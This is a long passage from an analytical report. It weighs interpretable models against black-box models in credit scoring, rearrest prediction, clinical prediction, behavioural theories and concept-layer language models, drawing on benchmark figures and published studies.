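FICO's *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers* (2018) compares FICO Score 9, a system of 13 scorecards, with a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. All three used the same predictors from a national sample of millions of credit files. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.905, and the other two had 0.901. Building the boosted model took 40 hours of work, while a set of scorecards typically took about 800.

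In a second test, on people with too little credit history for an ordinary score, FICO separated two possible causes of the gap:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scorecard with the usual constraints | 0.639 |
| Scorecard without them | 0.645 |
| Boosted trees without constraints | 0.647 |

The constraints account for 0.006 of the 0.008 gap, and the scorecard's form for at most the remaining 0.002. But the constraints also prevent results that a customer would find absurd. When FICO simulated people paying off card debt, the unconstrained boosted model lowered 9.2 per cent of their scores, while FICO Score 9 lowered none. Common programs can fit boosted trees with the same constraints, but FICO did not report testing such a model, so the comparison doesn't show that only a scorecard can avoid such results.

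FICO now fits an unconstrained model first and then approximates it with constrained scorecards. It used this method for a UK score and says the score's predictive power is close to the unconstrained model's, but gives no figures. FICO has an interest in defending scorecards, so its admission that boosted trees predicted slightly better is more credible. Practitioners have long had business reasons to accept slightly weaker predictions. Gayler argued in *Comment* (2006) that the nature of credit scoring pushes practitioners towards simple techniques, and that academics working on new ones tend to ignore business objectives.

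### The 2018 FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released about 10,000 records of homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record has 23 features from a credit bureau, and the label shows whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) attributes the high rate to the way the dataset was sampled, so accuracy figures from the dataset do not apply to our lender, whose default rate is 15 per cent.

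Rudin writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO's announcement of the winners describes the task more neutrally, as creating models with both high accuracy and explainability. Two of the award-winning teams submitted models that needed no separate explanation.

The winning team, from IBM, used an algorithm that searches for a short list of rules. Its model had two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360*, a paper by IBM researchers (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), gives the model's accuracy as 72 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind. That loss is four times what our lender would accept.

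The scoring method helps to explain why such a model could win. FICO showed experienced data scientists each entry's explanations without the model's predictions, and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70 per cent of the score and their speed for 30 per cent. According to Arya and colleagues, the score did not include how well the model predicted defaults. The prize is therefore good evidence that people could follow the two rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were as accurate as a standard model.

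A team that included Rudin won a separate recognition award with an additive model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model works.

1. Cut each feature at a few thresholds and give points for falling below each one. If risk should fall as the feature rises, these points can't be negative.
2. Group related features into ten subscales, such as one for the length of a person's credit history.
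3. Add the points within each subscale and convert the total into a probability of default.
4. Combine the ten probabilities in a weighted sum, with no negative weights, and convert it into the final risk.

One feature is an external estimate of creditworthiness, where higher is better. The model adds 0.782 points if the value is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. It subtracts 1.094 from everyone whose value is known. An applicant with a value of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets a total of 1.799 points after the subtraction. An applicant with a value of 73 is below only the last two and gets 0.269.

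The table gives average results from ten-fold cross-validation. "Cut features" are the yes-or-no features made in the first step, which Chen and colleagues also gave to the standard learners.

| Model | Accuracy, cut features | AUC, cut features | AUC, original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 | – |
| One-layer additive model | 73.6% | 0.805 | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 | 0.782 |
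| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| CART | 71.2% | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The additive model scores 0.024 higher than XGBoost when XGBoost uses only the original features, but 0.006 higher when both use the cut features. Preparing the features therefore mattered more than choosing between these two models. The baseline may also have been weak, since tuned XGBoost scored 0.797 on the same FICO data in *TabArena*, the public benchmark described earlier, without Chen and colleagues' features.

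Chen and colleagues also ran IBM's rule-finding algorithm, and report an accuracy of 71.1 per cent and an AUC of only 0.621. The AUC is puzzling, because when a model outputs only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters it classifies correctly. The two classes are about equal in size, so that average must be close to the accuracy, or about 0.71. Even at 0.71, the rules would rank applicants much less well than the additive model, because they put everyone into two groups, which is too coarse for a lender that sets interest rates by risk.

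Rudin concludes that interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on these data. The results support this for the additive model but not for the two rules, which were about two points less accurate than the best model.

### Newer baselines in credit

TabArena covers two more credit datasets, and its results come from researchers with no stake in the challenge. The table gives the AUC of tuned models, except for TabICL, which ran with its default settings.

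| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | XGBoost | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO challenge | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.801 (TabPFNv2) |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 (TabICL) |
| German Credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.790 (TabICL) |

On the FICO and credit card data, the EBM is within 0.005 of the best model in the table, while a plain linear model trails by 0.015 and 0.043 respectively. The FICO scores are also another reason to doubt Krishnamoorthy's, which are much higher. On German Credit, XGBoost is ahead of the EBM by 0.010, whereas Krishnamoorthy found the EBM ahead. Scores on that dataset vary by about 0.02 between splits, so neither result shows which model is better.

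A larger study is less favourable to simple models, although it did not set out to test them. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, two of them proprietary. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. Foundation models came first on 57 of the 70 test folds. If a scorecard only matches boosted trees on data like these, its AUC is probably about 0.014 below what is attainable.

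The 0.014 difference may misstate how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model. The study included logistic regression but no EBM or other GAM. It also compressed every table with more than 99 usable features into at most 99 combined features, which may have made the boosted trees less accurate.

Foundation models were also worse at predicting the overall default rate, which matters to banks. TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. With an error of that size, a lender with 150 defaults per 1,000 loans would have expected only 136. Logistic regression's errors averaged less than 0.1 points, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. Baesens and colleagues consider the bias a minor problem for approving loans but a serious one for managing risk across a portfolio. A lender could correct it by recalibrating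 the model on recent loans, so it is a weaker argument for a scorecard than a lasting difference in how well the models rank borrowers by risk would be.

### Predicting rearrest

The most quoted example of a tiny model that matches an opaque one comes from criminal justice. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 facts about a person, in bail and parole decisions. Angelino and colleagues (2018) built CORELS, an algorithm that finds a rule list and proves that no other list balances accuracy and length better. Its three-rule list for Broward County, Florida, quoted earlier, uses only age, sex and number of prior offences. Rudin, a co-author, reports that CORELS found the list in under a minute and that the list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

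However, COMPAS is a weak baseline. As Rudin notes, experts designed it from surveys instead of training it with a standard learning algorithm, so a model could match it and still be less accurate than boosted trees. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2017) made the more demanding comparison with standard machine-learning models, predicting several kinds of rearrest from the records of more than 33,000 people released from prisons in 15 US states in 1994. Support vector machines, boosted trees and ridge regression performed about equally well, and optimised scorecards matched them on many of the problems. Two older tree algorithms, CART and C5.0, did not produce models that were both accurate and readable. An analyst who tried only those two would have wrongly concluded that readable models cannot predict rearrest as well as black boxes.

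Researchers outside Rudin's group have found similar results. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) fitted a linear classifier to the Broward County data using just two features, age and number of prior convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS.

A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

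1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73 per cent

With three entries, it is about 3 per cent. Most single mistakes would hardly change a score based on 130 facts, but Rudin cites evidence that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

None of this settles whether a court should use such predictions, and a court might reasonably decide to use neither the black box nor the rule list. A little under half of the Broward County defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting that nobody would be is right about 55 per cent of the time. The best models improve on this by roughly 12 percentage points and are still wrong about one person in three. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so a model that predicts arrests well may still predict crime badly. Agreement among methods shows only that a more complex model using the same features is unlikely to predict better.

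### Clinical prediction

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the standard example of a readable model exposing a dangerous pattern. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Their model was a GAM with some two-feature terms, much like an EBM. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

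The model assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied that treatment to patients who needed it.

Held-out data could not reveal the problem, since the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A model that has learned the asthma pattern may even have a higher AUC than one that hasn't. In a GAM, the pattern appears as a separate term that a doctor can question and remove. A random forest trained on the same records could contain the pattern without anyone noticing. The study does not show how much harm removing the term would prevent, because no hospital compared the two versions on patients.

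Researchers can find such mistakes in black boxes too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. The researchers who reported this had to run special tests on the network to find it, whereas a reader of the pneumonia model only had to look at the list of terms.

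For a wider view of clinical prediction, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning. Their title states the conclusion, that machine learning brought no performance benefit. They divided 282 comparisons by risk of bias, meaning the risk that a flaw in a study's design had favoured one side, and measured the difference on the logit scale:

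logit(AUC) = log[AUC / (1 − AUC)]

In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in logit AUC between machine learning and logistic regression was zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the 137 at high risk, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of machine learning may therefore have come from poor validation.

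The interval for the better studies runs from an AUC of 0.71 to 0.78, which is too wide to establish equality at any tolerance used so far in this report. The review also counted single classification trees as machine learning, which lowers the machine-learning average, and it predates tabular foundation models. The heart attack survey by Bin Tareaf and colleagues provides newer and much more precise evidence of near-equality for one task.

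Complex models do better on some clinical tasks. TabArena includes a dataset on complications after a heart attack and scores models on it by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. The tuned linear model scored 0.589, the EBM 0.446 and a neural network called TabM 0.431. The linear model is clearly inadequate here. The EBM trailed TabM by 0.015, which is about as much as scores vary between splits, so the difference may be due to chance.

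Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin and colleagues studied a widely used black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. Doctors had not recognised this asymmetry as an early sign of risk. The researchers then built a much simpler model around it, which performed nearly as well. The black box gave them both a target for accuracy and the feature that made a simpler model possible.

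### New York's manholes

Rudin traces her interest in interpretable models to a project with the power company Con Edison that began in 2007. The project aimed to predict which New York City manholes would catch fire or explode, so that crews could inspect those first. The data included cable records from the late nineteenth century and trouble tickets typed by dispatchers.

On a fixed version of the table, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. In her later article, Rudin adds that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Showing the simple models to the company's engineers helped more than changing the algorithm. The engineers could see which features a prediction depended on, point out where these made no sense, and help to correct the data and redefine the problem. When the team refitted the models, the most accurate ones it found were sparse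 and used features developed during this process.

A benchmark would have shown a tie and would not have captured the improvement that followed. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that her first attempt with a black box was "a disaster" and that accuracy later became much better than the black boxes had ever achieved. None of these accounts gives a figure for the gain, so its size is hard to judge. They also do not report a black box fitted to the corrected data, which might have done just as well. The project is good evidence for using readable models while cleaning data, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable.

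Arya and colleagues at IBM describe a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree to predict the quality of chips during etching. A neural network was more accurate than the tree. The team used the network to give some training rows more weight than others, then refitted the tree, which raised its performance by about 13 per cent. The tree showed that certain pressures and acid concentrations mattered most. The engineers began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3 per cent. Without a comparison line running under the old settings, other changes at the factory could also explain the rise. The account also comes from the team that made the tool.

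Successes of this kind are more likely to be published than failures. Rudin is also an author of the additive model in the FICO challenge, the rule list, the prison study, the mammogram study and the manhole project. She writes that she has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. But people probably bring her problems where they expect a readable model to work, and her group is better at building such models than most analysts. An ordinary lender might therefore find a wider gap on the same data.

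Selective publication can also favour complex models. Rudin points out that reviewers often reject papers that report small gains or none, which encourages researchers to leave out accurate baselines or tune them poorly. A paper that introduces a new black box may then exaggerate its lead over simple models, just as a paper that introduces a new scorecard method may understate how far it trails black boxes. TabArena's results are more trustworthy on this point because it ran every method through the same procedure and was not written to promote scorecards or EBMs.

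### Whether people understand the simple model

All these comparisons assume that the simpler model is easier to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) tested this assumption in two areas of public policy. The researchers asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. By these measures, black-box models were about as understandable as interpretable ones, and the researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggest that seeing more of a model's workings may confuse people.

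Guessing a model's output is only one part of understanding it. Someone might correctly predict that a black box will refuse an applicant with large debts but be unable to find a fault like the asthma pattern. Still, the participants' difficulties are a reason to be wary of judging a model's readability by its structure. The data scientists in the FICO challenge had expert knowledge, and the winning entry gave them six conditions to read. A loan officer given Hoadley's 162 weights may do much worse. To find out, the lender can give its officers the scorecard and some past applications with the scores hidden, then count how often they reach the right decision and spot an error planted in the form.

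## Simple theories of human behaviour judged against machine learning

Economists and psychologists also compare flexible models with simple theories, such as a formula for how people weigh the prizes and probabilities in a lottery. A theory's raw error is hard to interpret because some of it comes from variation that the recorded features cannot predict. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that 55 per cent accuracy would be a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. A flexible learner fitted to the same features helps to estimate how much of the error a better theory could remove.

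### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues define a theory's completeness as

(naive rule's error − theory's error) / (naive rule's error − lowest achievable error)

where the naive rule is something crude, such as guessing at random. If the naive rule has an error of 100, the theory 60 and the best possible rule 50, the theory is (100 − 60) / (100 − 50) = 80 per cent complete.

Our lender's scorecard happens to have the same completeness, 80 per cent. Predicting that nobody defaults is wrong for 15 per cent of loans, while the scorecard is wrong for 11.8 per cent and the best baseline for 11.0 per cent. The scorecard therefore achieves 3.2 of the baseline's 4.0 percentage points of improvement. But if some unknown model could reduce the error to 10 per cent, the scorecard's true completeness would be only 64 per cent.

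The researchers used a lookup table to estimate the lowest achievable error. The table has one row for each combination of features and predicts the average or most common outcome among the training cases in that row. This method needs many cases per combination, which experimenters can arrange by giving everyone the same questions. A lender rarely sees two identical applicants, so it has to rely on learners such as boosted trees instead.

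The researchers applied the measure to three tasks. In the first, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory predicts these payments by allowing the value of money to rise less than proportionally with the amount. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people distorting probabilities, for instance by giving small chances too much weight. The naive rule used the lottery's average payout as its prediction.

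The second task was to predict which of three actions people choose in a game they have not played before. The theory, called the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, assumes that some players choose at random, others respond optimally to random players, and so on. On these data, it always predicted the action with the highest average payoff against a random opponent.

In the third task, people made up strings of eight flips to imitate a fair coin, and the models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two theories assumes that people avoid repeating recent outcomes.

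| Task and theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with no plainly inferior action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games whose best joint outcome needs an action the theory excludes | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
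| Games with one clearly better action against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitated coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's seemingly large error comes from different people valuing the same lottery differently, so the lookup table has almost as much error. A better formula for the same prizes and probabilities could hardly reduce it, but information about the people could. When the researchers sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the table's error fell to about 55, though on a somewhat different set of test cases.

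The coin flips are the opposite case. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* puts completeness at 24 per cent in its introduction, but its table of errors gives 14 per cent, and that figure is imprecise because the theory's improvement is about as large as its standard error. A lookup table that uses only the number of heads in the first seven flips reaches 59 per cent with just eight rows, so much of what the theories miss is simple enough to read. An earlier version of the work, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), already used human perception of randomness as its test case.

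For the first set of games, the researchers also tried bagged decision trees, a close relative of the random forest. The trees mispredicted 45 per cent of choices, and the lookup table 41 per cent. An analyst who treated the trees' error rate as the lowest achievable would have put the theory's completeness at about 81 per cent instead of 68.

### Restrictiveness

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, test for this with imaginary data:

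1. Generate random patterns of behaviour that obey only a few basic rules. For lotteries, a value must lie between the two prizes, and a plainly better lottery cannot have a lower value.
2. Fit the theory to each pattern and divide its error by the naive rule's error on the same pattern.
3. Average these ratios to get the theory's restrictiveness.

A restrictiveness of zero means the theory fits every pattern perfectly, and a value of one means it fits random patterns no better than the naive rule. The table shows restrictiveness beside completeness on real data. Of the lotteries, it includes only those with gains. For games, the task here is to predict how often people choose each action, which is harder than naming the most likely one.

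| Theory | Fitted parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with money valued at face value | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Noisy response to random play | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noisy responses | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory achieves 71 per cent of the possible improvement on random patterns, which makes its 95 per cent on real data less impressive. Assuming that people value money at face value lowers completeness by four points but makes the theory much more restrictive. Among the theories of how people play games, the noisy response to random play is the most attractive, because it fits about as well as the two-parameter version while ruling out more. These comparisons matter to a scientist who wants evidence that a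 theory describes people, but a lender has less reason to care how well its scorecard could have fitted made-up data.

Prospect theory has only three parameters, so counting them would not have revealed how flexible it is. But the restrictiveness measure depends on which random patterns the analyst considers plausible. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution of those patterns, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41.

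Both measures use whichever parameters fit best, although researchers usually have some idea beforehand of which values are plausible. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore draws the parameters from distributions based on earlier studies and averages the errors. On the same lotteries with gains, prospect theory's completeness falls from 97 per cent to 64, and expected utility's from 62 to 52. The completeness of a third theory, disappointment aversion, falls from 63 per cent to 2, so its success depends almost entirely on fitting the parameters. Averaging the errors penalises uncertainty about the parameters, and a forecaster who combined the draws into one prediction would do better.

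Expected utility scores much higher here than in the table partly because Einsiedler uses a cruder naive rule, the midpoint between the two prizes. If the naive rule were the average payout, the same errors would make expected utility only 24 per cent complete, while prospect theory would hardly change, at 95 per cent. A completeness figure therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the naive rule.

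### Scientific regret minimisation

Once a flexible model has revealed a gap, researchers can use its predictions to find what the theory lacks. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did this with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

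Their starting theory gave each of 20 kinds of character a value, from infants to dogs, and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They then followed a loop:

1. Fit the theory and an unconstrained neural network to the same decisions.
2. List the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
3. Look for what these dilemmas have in common and express it as a new term in the theory.
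4. Refit the theory and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

The usual method is to inspect the cases where a theory differs most from the data. But if *noise* is the random part of an observation,

average (data − theory)² = average (truth − theory)² + variance of noise

so the largest differences may be mostly noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently killed four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans. Chance could hardly produce such a result with 649 answers, so a recording fault seems more likely. The network predicted 17 per cent, and anyone revising the theory to fit the recorded figure would have made it worse.

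Comparing the theory with the network revealed a mistake in the theory. When a human was crossing illegally and an animal legally, the theory's two penalties could outweigh the human's higher value. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the car hit the human, while the network predicted 27 per cent and the true figure was 30 per cent. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, then similar rules for age, sex and other contrasts, and finally combinations of these rules.

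After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's. Its AUC had risen from 0.814 to 0.830, just below the network's 0.833. The gain was small because the first theory was already good, with about 96 per cent of the network's improvement in accuracy over a coin toss. The final theory contains three-way combinations, which make it harder to read than the original.

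The loop was more useful for discovering patterns. One was that people protect criminals less than they protect other humans when the alternative is to kill a dog. Searching millions of decisions for patterns can produce false discoveries, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in new experiments, with predictions registered in advance. By their significance tests, 36 of 38 comparisons came out as predicted. Twelve of the predictions were that no significant difference would appear, and success on those is weaker evidence.

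The method needs a network that estimates the truth better than the raw data do, which requires a large dataset. On small samples of the Moral Machine data, the network predicted worse than the theory and would have been a poor guide.

### Choosing between gambles

For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They built each family of theories as a neural network with restricted connections. The expected utility network, for example, could learn any curve for the value of money but had to multiply each value by its probability and add the results. The learned curve is the best version of that theory, so a poor result is evidence against the whole family and not just one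 formula.

The table gives the share of problems on which each model predicted the majority's choice.

| Model | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A curve for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Curves for money and probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind and when to use them | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |

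The unconstrained network's lead showed that people judge a gamble partly by what the other one offers. The researchers found that the network beat expected utility mainly on two kinds of problem. In the first kind, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In the second, people had to weigh likely losses against high uncertainty. The researchers therefore built the mixture model, which varies its blend of familiar curves from problem to problem and treats plainly inferior gambles separately.

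The mixture had a slightly lower squared error than the unconstrained network, although it was 0.7 points less accurate at predicting majorities. But it is only partly readable, because a psychologist can plot its four curves while two further neural networks control how they are blended. Peterson and colleagues could summarise those networks only approximately, for example by showing that the largest and smallest outcomes help to predict which money curve the networks weight more heavily.

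The older theories did better than the unconstrained network when the researchers trained on about as much data as earlier studies typically had, and worse when they used the full dataset. As the number of loans grew, the lender's scorecards followed the same pattern. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple. If so, some theories that match machine learning today may fall behind as experiments get larger.

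### Centaur as a general baseline

Few psychologists can collect thousands of choice problems for every question they study. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) offer a baseline that covers many experiments at once. They built the model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 experiments, which include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

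Centaur predicted the choices of participants held out of training better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average log-likelihood corresponds to a probability of about 64 per cent for people's actual choices, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Part of this lead may come from Centaur's access to each person's earlier choices, which can reveal individual habits, whereas the researchers fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody.

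They then used Centaur to improve a readable theory of how people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, first proposed that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy fitted people's choices better than the three in the original study. Its AIC, a score that rises with poor fit and extra parameters, so that lower is better, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

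The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product that a more reliable expert approved, even though it had fewer good ratings. Replacing the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of its two parts lowered the AIC to 71.7, so the readable theory matched Centaur.

This is weaker evidence than the Moral Machine study provides. The product experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the analysis used only the people held out of Centaur's training, probably about ten. The researchers used the same people's data to find the flaw and to measure the improvement, and they reported no new experiment to confirm it. Their conclusion that people combine two rules of thumb is also hard to distinguish from the older idea that people add up weighted ratings. If the average applies to the two rules' scores, the result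 is a weighted sum of the four ratings.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. A model can reproduce people's choices without producing them the way people do. Binz and colleagues have some evidence beyond choices. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did, and Centaur predicted human choices in economic games far better than it predicted an artificial agent's. But they too describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as future work.

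This objection does little to weaken Centaur's use in finding gaps in theories, because a baseline does not have to work the way the human mind does. A more practical risk is that Centaur may predict a choice from something a theory of the task should leave out, such as a person's habit of repeating the last answer. Researchers can check for this by hiding the earlier choices and seeing whether Centaur still predicts better than the theory.

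## Interpretable neural networks compared with unconstrained ones

Text and images are a harder test for interpretable models than tables. People can nearly always tell whether a photograph shows a chair, so image labels contain little of the noise that favours simple models in credit or criminal justice. The next word of a sentence is less certain, but developers train language models on trillions of words, which is enough data to detect even a small loss of accuracy. Single pixels also mean nothing to a reader, as with the mammograms, so researchers have to constrain features that the network learns.

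A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, which each update them using the surrounding tokens. A last step converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If the loss rises by 0.1, the typical probability of a correct token falls by about 10 per cent. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly six times the product of the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and the number of tokens.

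A lender can fit boosted trees as a baseline in minutes before it searches for an interpretable scorecard. But an unconstrained language model takes about as much compute to train as an interpretable one of the same size, so researchers usually compare the two on small networks and extrapolate to larger ones.

### Concepts and prototypes in images

A concept bottleneck model bases every prediction on a layer of human-named concepts. One part of the network estimates, for example, whether a bird has red wings and a hooked beak. A second part, often just a weighted sum, predicts the species from those estimates alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2020. On photographs of 200 bird species, their best bottleneck model was right about 80 per cent of the time, two to three percentage points below an ordinary network. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, the bottleneck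 model did at least as well as the ordinary network.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a cardinal because its crest closely matches the crest in one training photograph and its beak matches the beak in another. In 2019, a group that included Rudin reported that adding prototypes to several standard networks lowered their accuracy on the same birds by at most 3.5 percentage points.

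*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a loss of accuracy as a frequent result of forcing predictions through concepts. Some researchers reduce the loss with a side channel, a set of unnamed neurons that carry extra information past the concepts, but then the concepts no longer explain the whole prediction. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* instead trains the step from concepts to labels partly on the output of an opaque teacher network. The baseline then helps train the constrained model as well as setting its target, much as boosted trees guided the search for sparse trees.

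Even a strict bottleneck can carry hidden information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. If the estimate for "red wings" is always 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another, the second part of the network can distinguish the species by the last digit. Leakage narrows the accuracy gap but makes the explanation misleading, because the prediction depends on something other than wing colour.

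### A concept layer in a language model

Researchers have mostly tried these designs on small networks. The company Guide Labs built a much larger one, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

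Just before the last step, Steerling-8B splits the final list of 4,096 numbers into three lists that add up to it.

1. Estimate how strongly each of 33,732 named concepts is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. Multiply each list by its estimate and add the results.
2. Do the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the network learns in order to capture information that the labels miss.
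3. Subtract both sums from the original list. Whatever is left is the remainder.
4. Convert each part into points towards every possible token.

The last step only multiplies and adds, so the points from the three parts sum exactly to the token's score. Suppose the token "goal" scores 5.5, with 2.0 points from named concepts, 3.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If the named concept "football" supplies 1.5 of the 2.0 points, deleting its contribution at this stage lowers the score to 4.0.

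The concept names come from a labelling system that tags millions of documents, merges the tags into concepts and marks which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. Training then penalises the network for missing those concepts, for leaving too much to the unnamed part and for repeating the named information there.

The sum would be exact even if the concept lists were random numbers, because the remainder makes up any difference. In normal use the layer therefore passes on everything that an ordinary network would. It constrains the model mainly during training, through the penalties and by randomly dropping the remainder. When Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a test model with 1.5 billion parameters, its loss was clearly worse throughout training, and its accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a passage levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of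 36. They judged this too large a drop in performance and kept the remainder, so their favourable results apply to a layer that lets information bypass the concepts, not to a strict bottleneck.

They also justify the design by the Rashomon effect, which means that many different networks can be equally accurate, so an explanation fitted after training describes only one of them. A fixed list of concepts gives every training run the same vocabulary, but two runs could still attribute the same prediction to different concepts.

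### The comparison at matched compute

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of model. Two predict the next token, as most language models do, and two are diffusion models, which can fill in masked tokens in any order. Only one family of each kind has the concept layer. All four used the same data and optimiser.

For each family they set four compute budgets and trained several sizes of model at each, giving the smaller models more tokens so that the totals matched. They fitted a curve to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point, and fitted a power law across the four budgets:

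lowest loss = a × compute^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate fit to all the runs estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Family | Compute budgets | α | Loss with unlimited resources (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
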